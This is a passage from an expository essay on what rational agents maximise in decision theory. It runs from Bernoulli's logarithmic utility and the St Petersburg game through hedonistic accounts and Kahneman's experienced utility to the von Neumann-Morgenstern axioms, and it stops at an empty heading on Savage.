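# Subjective Value in Decision Theory: What Rational Agents Are Said to Maximise, and Whether It Can Be Defined and Measured

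## What expected-value choice requires of subjective value

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose among options, such as taking the bus or a taxi, especially when the agent is unsure what each will bring. The standard rule is that a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected value, which is roughly the one whose possible results are best on average when weighted by their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that "value" here means value according to the agent. Economists use the rule to model finance and strategic games, and philosophers mostly treat it as a standard of rational choice.

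The rule doesn't specify what subjective value is. People who accept the rule have taken it to be a feeling of satisfaction, the strength of a desire, a judgement about what is good, a signal in the brain, or only a number that summarises what the agent prefers. An argument that works for one of these may fail for another. But they all have the same role in the formula, so it makes sense to begin there.

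### The rule

An outcome is a way things may turn out for the agent, described as fully as matters to the agent. Write v(x) for the value of outcome x. A gamble is an option that yields different outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. To find its expected value, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁·v(x₁) + p₂·v(x₂) + … + pₙ·v(xₙ)

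The economist Ivan Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives the example of a lottery with 10,000 tickets at five euros each. The winner gets a holiday in Greece and the price of the ticket back. Suppose the buyer values the holiday at 60,000 and the loss of five euros at −7. The expected value of buying a ticket is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If staying out of the lottery has value zero, a rational agent doesn't buy a ticket.

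The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say where the 60,000 and the −7 come from, because neither is a price. Moscati calls the meaning of such numbers "a controversial issue".

### Why money cannot be the value

The first people to use a rule of this form used money as v. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. He held that the game is worth five shillings, the average of the two sums, to the second player. Most scholars in the new field agreed with him for about fifty years.

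In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice game for which expected value gives an absurd answer. Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728 by replacing the die with a coin, and later writers called his version the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, and four if it comes on the third, with the payment doubling on each further toss. Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the payment is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected payment. Because there are infinitely many possible tosses, the expected payment is infinite. Yet, as Nicolaus observed, any fairly reasonable man in Paul's position would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

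Nicolaus proposed changing the probabilities. He thought that people of good sense treat very improbable events as impossible, so the game's enormous but improbable prizes count for nothing. Cramer instead changed the values. If every sum above 2²⁴ ducats (nearly 17 million) is worth the same to Paul, the game is worth about 13 ducats. If the value of a sum is its square root, the game is worth a little less than three.

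Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli took the same approach as Cramer without knowing of his letter, and developed it at far greater length. His 1738 *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* starts from a simpler case than the coin game. A very poor man obtains a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. He would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, although the average payment is 10,000. A rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so a rule based only on the sums of money cannot be right for both.

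Bernoulli's replacement was a hypothesis about how value grows with wealth. Suppose a person holds x ducats and gains a tiny further amount dx. The gain in value, dy, is proportional to dx and inversely proportional to x:

dy = b·dx/x, and so y = b·log(x/a)

where a is the fortune at the start and b is a constant. On this measure equal ratios of wealth have equal value: going from 50 ducats to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. To price a gamble, Bernoulli took the expected value of the logarithms and asked which certain holding has that same value. Since averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers and taking a root, the answer is the geometric mean of the possible final holdings.

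A person with 100 ducats faces an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, so she will end with either 200 or 50. Her expected holding is 125 ducats, and by the old rule the gamble is worth 25 ducats to her. On the logarithmic measure, doubling her fortune and halving it cancel out. Taking the gamble is worth the same to her as holding √(200 × 50) = 100 ducats, which she already has, so she should be indifferent to it. With a different starting fortune, the same gamble would have a different value relative to what she already has.

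| Fortune before the gamble | Possible final holdings | Certain holding of equal value | Worth of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 160 or 10 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 200 or 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 300 or 150 | about 212 | about +12 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 or 950 | about 1,022 | about +22 |

The last column approaches 25 as the fortune grows, which agrees with Bernoulli's remark that the old rule stays approximately valid when the stakes are small compared with what the person owns. His own rule also explains why insurance can benefit both sides. Suppose a merchant ships goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost, and the insurer charges 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should still pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should accept if he owns more than about 14,243.

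If value is the logarithm of wealth, the St Petersburg game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone with a hundred and about six to someone with a thousand. But the expected logarithm can still be infinite if the prizes grow fast enough, for example if the prize on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ. Cramer's ceiling on value avoids this problem, because a value that never passes some maximum cannot have an infinite expectation.

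### Why an order of outcomes is not enough

Cramer's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm both increase with money, so they rank all sums of money the same way. Yet for a player with nothing, the St Petersburg game is worth 2.9 ducats under Cramer's function and two under Bernoulli's. The value of a gamble must therefore depend on more than how the utilities rank its outcomes.

Two people who rank three outcomes in the same order should sometimes choose differently if they maximise expected value. Suppose one person's values for the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2 and 3. Each can have either the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with an even chance of the worst or the best. The gamble has an expected value of 1.5 for both people, so the first should take the gamble, since the middle outcome is worth only 1 to them, and the second should take the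 middle outcome, which is worth 2 to them.

On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers carries information, so 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 3 represent the same facts. The expected-value rule needs an interval scale, on which ratios of differences also carry information. In Celsius, for example, the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and this remains true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. In general, if v is one set of numbers on an interval scale, the only other acceptable sets have the form a·v + b, with a positive. Doubling 0, 1, 3 and adding ten gives 10, 12, 16. The even gamble between the worst and best outcomes now has expected value 13, which still beats the middle outcome's 12.

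Ratios of differences matter because of how the formula weighs a gamble against a sure thing. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise beats the middle outcome exactly when

p > (v(middle) − v(worst)) / (v(best) − v(worst))

For the person with values 0, 1, 3 the threshold is one third, and for the person with values 0, 2, 3 it is two thirds. Shifting or stretching the scale does not change this fraction. In Bernoulli's equation, b sets the unit and a sets the zero, and none of his verdicts depends on b. One can also use the inequality in reverse to infer the scale from the gambles a person accepts, which is the idea behind the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Nothing so far permits comparisons between persons, because the zero and the unit can be chosen separately for each agent.

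### Five demands

Any candidate for subjective value therefore has to meet several conditions at once:

- It belongs to the agent who is choosing.
- It gives each outcome one number.
- It makes differences between outcomes comparable in size.
- The number it gives an outcome does not depend on how probable the outcome is.
- It can explain the agent's choice or justify it.

The value must be the agent's own, a point that came up while Bernoulli was still defending his paper. In a letter of 1732, Nicolaus accepted his cousin's method for a man who weighs his own prospects, but thought the case different for a judge who must value the players' prospects fairly. Bernoulli gave the example of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner will value that gain more than a poorer man does, although the logarithm implies that he should value it less.

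Assigning one number to each outcome is a strong requirement because any two numbers can be ordered, so the agent must be able to compare every pair of outcomes. Decision theorists call this condition completeness. Many sensible people could not say whether it is better for two more people in the world to be literate or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether an agent must be able to rank these outcomes.

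Expected-value choice requires that the value of an outcome not depend on its probability. If the value of owning 200 ducats could change with the chance of getting them, any choice could be made to come out best by adjusting the values, and the rule would forbid nothing. The rule can still account for an agent's hatred of suspense, but only as part of the outcome's description, so that 200 ducats after a sleepless night is a different outcome from 200 ducats without one. Nicolaus's own solution to the coin game meets this condition, but it departs from the rule by weighting outcomes with something other than their probabilities.

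The last demand causes the most trouble. Moscati distinguishes a normative use of the theory, which tells people what they ought to choose, from a descriptive use, which aims to describe what they do choose. In either use, we would like to say that Anna declined the gamble because its expected value was too low. This explains her choice if the values are something about Anna apart from her preferences, but not if they are worked out from her preferences, including her preference about this very gamble. Someone who thinks values are derived from preferences can answer that the formula then describes a consistent set of preferences, and that consistency is all the justification a choice needs. Much of the disagreement about subjective value is over whether that answer is good enough.

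### What "utility" has meant

The quantity in the formula is usually called "utility", and this name has obscured the question of what the quantity is. In plain English the word means usefulness, as John Broome (1991) notes in *Utility*. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to the tendency of an object to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he took to be equivalent. John Stuart Mill used the word as a short name for the principle that such usefulness should guide conduct.

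Economists then applied the word "utility" to the person instead of the object. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, finds two meanings in their work. In judgements about policy, a person's utility is her good, or how well off she is. In the theory of choice, utility is the value of a function that represents her preferences, so one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. A person can prefer something that is worse for her. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, describes how he brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day, and so preferred thorough brushing in the sense of being disposed to choose it, until his dentist hinted that it was wearing his teeth out.

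Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes a 1999 passage in which the economist Amartya Sen lists further meanings of "utility", namely pleasure or happiness, the fulfilment of desire, and a representation of choice. She objects that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all meant happiness and never desire-fulfilment, but this disputes who held which view, not the list itself. She also quotes the economist Arthur Pigou, who noticed that colleagues were using "utility" for intensity of desire although the word suggests satisfaction. He proposed "desiredness" instead, but the term did not catch on. Sen (1991), in *Utility*, had replied to Broome's article in the year it appeared, and Broome (1991) answered him in *A Reply to Sen*.

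By the technical definition of "utility", a person who satisfies the theory maximises expected utility. If "utility" also means her good, it seems to follow that she maximises her expected good, so that one hour of something worthwhile for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds that implausible on its face, and thinks economists came to believe it mainly because they used "utility" in both senses. This ambiguity doesn't explain Bernoulli's view, since he wrote in Latin and used the term *emolumentum*, which Broome would translate as "good" or "benefit". It is safer to keep "utility" for the number that represents preferences, and to leave open whether that number measures subjective value.

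### A standard for the answers

The everyday notion of value is too loose to have a scale, so the ordinary meaning of the word can't settle that question. A decision theorist can instead offer an exact concept to replace the everyday one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication", and in 1950 described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

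Carnap judged a replacement for an old concept by four tests. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the same cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps to state laws. And it should be simple, though simplicity only decides between candidates that do well on the other tests. The new concept can still differ from the old one in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* repeats his example of the whale, which people commonly counted as a fish. Biologists found it useful to define fish in a way that excludes whales, and their definition replaced the older usage.

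Bernoulli's logarithm does well on these tests, except for similarity. It is exact, simple and fruitful, since it yields the insurance results and a rule for spreading risk. Suppose a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. His expectation is worth 6,751 ducats if he uses one ship and 7,033 if he divides the cargo between two. But the logarithm fits only the pauper and the rich man, not the prisoner, and it leaves out everything people value other than wealth. Cramer had put the matter more broadly. He wrote of the pleasure that a sum of money causes, and of the satisfaction that a hundred million gives beyond ten million, as if the quantity in the formula were something a person feels.

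## Subjective value as felt satisfaction

According to hedonism, the oldest account of the quantity in the formula, the value of an outcome is a feeling, the pleasure it brings the agent minus the pain. This view meets several of the five demands easily. A feeling belongs to the person who has it. It exists apart from her preferences, so it can explain them. Anna, for example, declined the gamble because she expected it to leave her feeling worse on balance. A meal and a concert can both please her, so they can go on the same scale. Hedonism also gives a reason for the shape of Bernoulli's curve, since an extra ducat presumably pleases a rich man less than a poor one.

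In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham held that the value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. His method for judging an act is to add up all the pleasures it would bring her, including later ones, and subtract the pains. Certainty plays the same role as probability in the expected-value formula, so intensity and duration determine the value of the outcome itself. Bentham thought that people already reason this way about property. They will pay more for an estate if they will hold it for longer, are surer of getting it, or will get it sooner.

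He also had two tests for when feelings are equal, which Skyrms and Narens quote from his manuscripts in *Measuring the hedonimeter* (2019). Two pains are equal if a person doesn't care which one he escapes. A pleasure equals a pain if he doesn't care whether he has both or neither. The second test puts pleasures and pains on one scale, on opposite sides of zero.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons built a theory of prices on this basis. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he treated economics as a calculus of pleasure and pain and took over Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure valuable. He inferred amounts of feeling from choices. In 1866 he had argued that when we choose one course over another, we show that we expect more pleasure from it, and that our estimates are most precise when we hesitate. But he doubted that anyone could measure feelings directly. A unit of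 pleasure, he wrote in a passage that *Economic essays* quotes, "is difficult even to conceive". A critic in the *Saturday Review* objected in 1871 that he could make no sense of the statement that the pleasure of a beefsteak is to that of a glass of beer as five to four. Hesitation can show that two pleasures are about equal, but not the ratio between unequal ones.

### Edgeworth's unit

The economist Francis Edgeworth tried to supply the missing unit. Psychologists were then studying sensation by finding the smallest change in a stimulus that a person could notice. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), took the just-perceivable increment of pleasure as his unit, so that the intensity of a pleasure is the number of noticeable steps between it and zero. He imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would trace a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. If h(t)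 is the height of the curve at time t, her happiness between times a and b is the area under it:

H = ∫ₐᵇ h(t) dt

Ten minutes of a pleasure six steps above zero therefore count for 60, as much as thirty minutes of a pleasure two steps above zero. Edgeworth had already proposed this trade-off between intensity and duration as a practical rule in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879).

The sum makes sense only if every step is worth the same. Edgeworth argued that if a person preferred one just-perceivable step to another, the preferred step would have to contain more pleasure. It would then consist of at least two perceivable steps, which contradicts the assumption that it was only one. He admitted that this was no proof. He called the equality of the steps a first principle, and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no material difference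 between them.

The argument has a gap, because one step could exceed another by an amount too small to notice. The person would then be indifferent between the two single steps, but the unnoticed differences would add up over many steps. A hundred steps near zero might contain much less pleasure than a hundred steps further up.

Edgeworth raised other difficulties himself. When the same rise in temperature feels different to two hands, physicists can rely on a thermometer, but pleasure can be judged only by how it feels. Time may also seem to pass faster in some states than in others. Perhaps a state three steps above zero that runs at double speed should score six, and a state two steps above zero at normal speed should score two. He also conceded that people do not treat a future unit of pleasure as equal to a present one, and would do so only "in the limit of perfect evolution". So he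 did not claim that people now choose the largest area under the curve.

### Why economists gave up the feeling

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto saw that the theory of demand could do without amounts of pleasure. Suppose a shopper has twelve euros, bread costs one euro a loaf and cheese two euros a piece, and her pleasure is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of pieces of cheese. Her best basket is six loaves and three pieces of cheese, which scores 18, while four of each would score 16. Squaring every score changes these to 324 and 256, but she would still buy the same basket, and the same is true at any other prices. Her purchases show how she ranks baskets, but not how much more pleasure one gives her than another.

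Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives two reasons why economists found the change attractive, especially after the British economist John Hicks restated the theory in 1939. They could drop a psychology of pleasure that they thought outdated, and they could work from observable choices instead of feelings that only the person who has them can report.

Lionel Robbins attacked the use of feelings to judge policy. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from a sum of money than another does, because people can look only into their own minds. An economist who says that a tax on the rich takes less happiness from them than it brings the poor is therefore making a value judgement.

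Neither argument shows that subjective value isn't a feeling. Pareto's result concerns choices between baskets the shopper is certain to get, but choices between gambles depend on more than how she ranks the outcomes. Robbins objected to comparisons between people, but maximising expected value requires a scale for only one person. Edgeworth, however, had argued that comparing one's own pleasures involves the same sort of difficulty as comparing other people's. If he was right, someone who says she enjoyed a holiday ten years ago more than last night's dinner is also making a comparison nobody else can check.

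### Experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision theorists Wakker and Sarin revived the measurement of pleasure in the late twentieth century. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from "experienced utility", how good or bad it feels. In one example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him, although their experienced utilities are very different.

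They start from "instant utility", which is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. They deny that being private makes it impossible to measure. Loudness is private too, yet people's reports of it rise with the physical intensity of the sound in much the same way from one person to the next. Pleasure also has a neutral point, as felt temperature does. If someone keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer one, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold.

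To get from moments to a whole experience, Kahneman and colleagues lay down three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time to an experience leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical assumptions, they prove that these conditions hold if and only if experiences can be ranked by

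∫ f(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time t, and f is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral rating. The function is there because a pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. If one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, then f must give the first three times the weight, and adding up the raw ratings would give the wrong answer. Raw ratings may be summed only under a stronger condition: if two experiences both get the same increase in rating for the same length of time, their ranking must stay the same.

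Skyrms and Narens point out that duration here plays the role of probability in a gamble. An hour with forty minutes at one intensity and twenty at another resembles a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first. The resulting scale has a real zero, but its unit is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Peter's numbers by ten and leave Paul's alone, a sum across the two men can favour a different outcome, although their feelings haven't changed. The scale therefore lacks Edgeworth's natural unit, but one agent's expected values can be calculated without it.

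The three conditions only rank experiences, and a ranking isn't enough to choose between gambles. To get a scale with meaningful differences, Kahneman and colleagues add another assumption, that the total for two experiences in a row is the sum of their separate totals.

The third condition is the most doubtful, because it ignores what came before and after. A strenuous walk is less attractive after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the ratings during the walk already reflect the tiredness. But *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find stretches of life whose ratings capture everything relevant and which are independent of the other stretches one might combine them with.

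### Choosing the longer pain

If people choose whatever feels best, they should never choose a longer painful experience over one that is the same but ends sooner. Kahneman and three co-workers tested this in 1993. In one trial, each participant held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. Half the participants had the short trial first. All the participants later chose which trial to repeat.

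Of 32 participants, 22 chose the longer trial. The choice depended on whether they had felt the water get warmer. Among the 21 whose pain ratings fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11. The average rating in the group of 21 fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90, on a scale from 0 to 14. If raw ratings can be added together and the pain fell steadily, the extra half-minute added about 190 point-seconds of pain for this group. The experimenters repeated the study with 37 new participants who gave no ratings during the trials, and 65 per cent chose the longer one.

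Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember. People judge a past experience by roughly the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and its length hardly matters. For the group of 21, if 8.5 was also the peak, this average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so they remember the long trial as the better one.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, rated their pain every minute and later judged the total amount. The average of peak and end pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the later judgement. The correlation for duration was only 0.03, although the procedures varied in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13. In a second study, of 682 patients, they randomly assigned half to have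 the tube left in place for about a minute after the examination. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and the patients in this group judged the whole procedure less unpleasant. These results are evidence about memory, and the cold-water study is better evidence about choice, as is a similar study in which people preferred an unpleasant noise followed by four seconds of a quieter one to the first noise alone.

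These results count against Jevons's assumption that a person's choice reveals which course promises more pleasure, but they don't show that people value something other than feeling. When researchers described a long and a short trial side by side and asked people to choose, almost everyone picked the short one. The participants in the cold-water study seem to have misjudged how much pain they had felt, and a hedonist can accept that people make such mistakes. The experiments also covered only short episodes with passive participants, and none mixed pleasure with pain.

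### Choosing against predicted happiness

People are also poor at predicting their own feelings. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants could not foresee how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of daily exposure. The hedonist can blame error here too, but less easily when people choose an option that they expect to make them less happy.

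Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, asked people to imagine pairs of options, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a worse-paid one that leaves more. Respondents said which would make them happier and which they would choose. The two answers agreed more than four times out of five, but the exceptions were systematic. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers controlled for predicted happiness.

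Those choices were hypothetical. In 2014, the same researchers reported a survey of 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The rankings implied substantially different trade-offs, for example between prestige and other features of a post, than the students' predictions of happiness did. Their predictions of overall life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to those in the rankings.

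The high rate of agreement in the first study doesn't establish hedonism, because people usually expect to be happy when they get what they want, whatever their reason for wanting it. Harsanyi gives the example of a sports fan who is pleased that his team won. The fan is pleased because he already wanted it to win, so the pleasure can't explain the desire.

### Wanting what one will never feel

Harsanyi's main objection to hedonism is that people want things to happen in the world as well as in their own minds. They want to be loved and to succeed, and would not settle for a convincing illusion of either. This objection is not decisive as it stands, because a hedonist also has reason to avoid illusions. Harsanyi himself notes that someone who builds her life on false beliefs will make bad practical decisions.

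This complication doesn't arise when the person can have no later feelings. Suppose a mother buys life insurance for her children. She will be dead when it pays out, so she won't enjoy the result. The hedonist can say that she is buying peace of mind. But a forged policy at half the price would give her the same peace of mind, provided she never discovered the forgery, and would leave her with more to spend. If peace of mind were all she wanted, she should hope to be sold the forgery, and she plainly doesn't.

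The hedonist can answer that she *ought* to maximise felt satisfaction, whatever she in fact wants. The man with the toasters makes this attractive, since he is clearly worse off with the one that shocks him, even though he has no preference against it. But he has nothing to gain from the shock, so his case shows that feelings matter without showing that nothing else does. The mother does have something to gain, as she sees it. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard. To apply it to the mother, the hedonist would need an argument that only feelings are good for her. Even if that argument succeeded, it would establish what is good for her, whereas the rule of expected value uses value according to her.

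## Subjective value as a representation of preferences

The mother who buys life insurance prefers the real policy to the forgery, and a constructivist starts from that preference, which may come from love, duty or habit. On this view, utility is only a number that describes what she prefers, and expected-value choice needs no other kind of subjective value. The philosopher James Dreier coined the name "constructivism". Lara Buchak, in her chapter on decision theory for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, uses it more widely, for any view that defines utility from preferences, even if its holders think utility is also something real in the mind. The stricter view, on which utility is only a description, has the advantage of needing no psychology.

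Pareto's result covers only choices without risk, so it doesn't rule out an interval scale. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles can fix such a scale, provided the preferences are consistent in certain ways.

### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is close to 1 she will take the gamble, and if p is close to 0 she will take Bangkok. The method known as the standard gamble is to adjust p until she is indifferent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example this happens at p = 3/4. If we give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, Bangkok must have the same utility as the gamble:

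u(Bangkok) = ¼·0 + ¾·1 = 0.75

This calculation assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences. A ≼ B means that she likes B at least as much as A, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. {pA, (1 − p)B} is the gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or gambles.

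- Completeness: A ≼ B or B ≼ A. She can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p for which B ~ {pC, (1 − p)A}. However bad A is, some chance of C makes up for the risk of it.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1 − p)C} ≼ {pB, (1 − p)C}. If two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, that prize makes no difference to which gamble she prefers.

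The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that, of any two gambles, she prefers the one with the higher expected utility. It is easy to check that anyone who maximises expected utility meets the conditions. The converse is more surprising, but the standard gamble contains most of its proof.

If an agent ranks one outcome best and another worst, and isn't indifferent between them, she must prefer a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. Suppose one gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and another gives a 60 per cent chance, and each otherwise yields the worst. Both yield the best outcome with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first yields the best outcome and the second yields the worst. By independence, she prefers the first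 gamble.

Continuity implies that, for every outcome x, there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. There is only one such p, because she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. Let u(x) be that p.

Now take any gamble that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Independence lets us replace each outcome with the equally good gamble on the best and worst outcomes. The result can end only in the best outcome or the worst, and its chance of ending in the best is

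p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

which is the expected utility of the original gamble. Since she prefers larger chances of the best outcome, she prefers gambles with higher expected utility. (The proof also assumes that she treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equal to a simple gamble with the same final probabilities.)

The utility of Bangkok is just the chance of Cardiff that she would accept in exchange for it, so no feeling or desire enters at any step. If she meets the conditions, this one number also determines many of her other preferences. For example, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Bangkok, a 20 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.65, so she must prefer a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, although nobody has asked her about either gamble. As Buchak notes, this also means that the theory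 doesn't rely on introspection. Bernoulli gave everyone the same logarithmic curve, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern let each person have her own, even if she couldn't say what it is.

The conditions fix u only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Instead of 0, 0.75 and 1, we could give the holidays 1, 4 and 5, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. This gives the interval scale that the expected-value rule needs, but it still doesn't let us compare values between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent at p = 3/4, even if one has always longed to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option.

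Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of winning ten dollars could justify any risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence is more controversial because the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles for which many thoughtful people's preferences violate it.

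### An explication of rational preference

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, offered conditions of this kind as an explication of rational preference. They didn't try to say what value is, because they thought value theory could make progress without settling that question, just as physics had without settling what matter is. They modelled their approach on Peano's axioms for arithmetic, which isolate some formal properties of numbers without defining what numbers are.

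Davidson and colleagues began with an agent's ranking of a set of alternatives. Preference and indifference must each be transitive, and for any two alternatives x and y in the set, the agent must prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent between them, and only one of these can hold. A ranking of mountains by height also meets these conditions, so they can't capture everything about preference. Davidson and colleagues claimed only that the conditions are necessary for a ranking to be rational.

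To defend transitivity, they imagine Mr S., whose head of department offers him three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the higher rank outweighs a small loss of salary. But he prefers the third to the first, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Whichever job he takes, he would rather have another. The head of department can therefore charge him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, another $25 to move up to full professor, and a further fee to move back to assistant.

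A ranking doesn't tell people what to do when they face risk. Congressman Wright has introduced a bill to fund schools, with a clause that denies money to districts that practise racial discrimination. A weakened bill without the clause will certainly pass, but the full bill has only one chance in three. Wright likes the full bill best and defeat least. He should drop the clause if the difference in value between the full and the weakened bill is less than twice the difference between the weakened bill and defeat. Davidson and colleagues therefore add combinations in which each alternative has a probability. Their eight axioms vary slightly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's and yield the same kind of scale.

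They replied to philosophers such as Ralph Barton Perry and C. I. Lewis, who held that we can rank preferences or pleasures but can't measure the gaps between them. Perry objected that nobody can say one thing is preferred twice as much as another. But we can measure longitude, even though nobody can say that one city has twice the longitude of another except relative to a chosen zero meridian. The same reply applies to the critic who could make no sense of Jevons's ratio between a beefsteak and a glass of beer. An interval scale requires ratios between differences, and the standard gamble gives those ratios a meaning.

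Davidson and colleagues also tried to show that preferences which violate the axioms make rational choice impossible. Suppose someone ranks four prizes as gold, silver, bronze and nothing. She is indifferent between silver and an even chance of gold or bronze, and between bronze and an even chance of silver or nothing. The prizes are then evenly spaced in value, so silver should be worth a 2/3 chance of gold. But she is also indifferent between silver and a 3/5 chance of gold. If she is offered a choice between silver and a 5/8 chance of gold, she should prefer the gamble because 5/8 is more than 3/5, but she should also prefer silver because 5/8 is less than 2/3.

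They thought that one could construct examples like this for any preferences under uncertainty that violate their axioms. But to derive the figure of 2/3, we have to replace bronze inside one gamble with another gamble that she likes equally well, and that step assumes independence. Someone who rejects independence can accept all three indifferences and choose the 5/8 gamble without contradicting herself. The argument against Mr S. is stronger, because his preferences leave him with no acceptable choice even if we don't assume independence.

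Davidson and colleagues admitted that their explication doesn't fit every case. In their example, Mr A. is dining with a friend and would rather pay the bill than let his friend pay, but would most like to toss a coin for it. This preference violates their axiom that a gamble between two alternatives is never better than both. A defender can reply that paying after a coin toss is a different outcome from simply paying. But then we need to know what Mr A. enjoys before we can describe his options, which constructivism was supposed to make unnecessary.

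### What Savage adds

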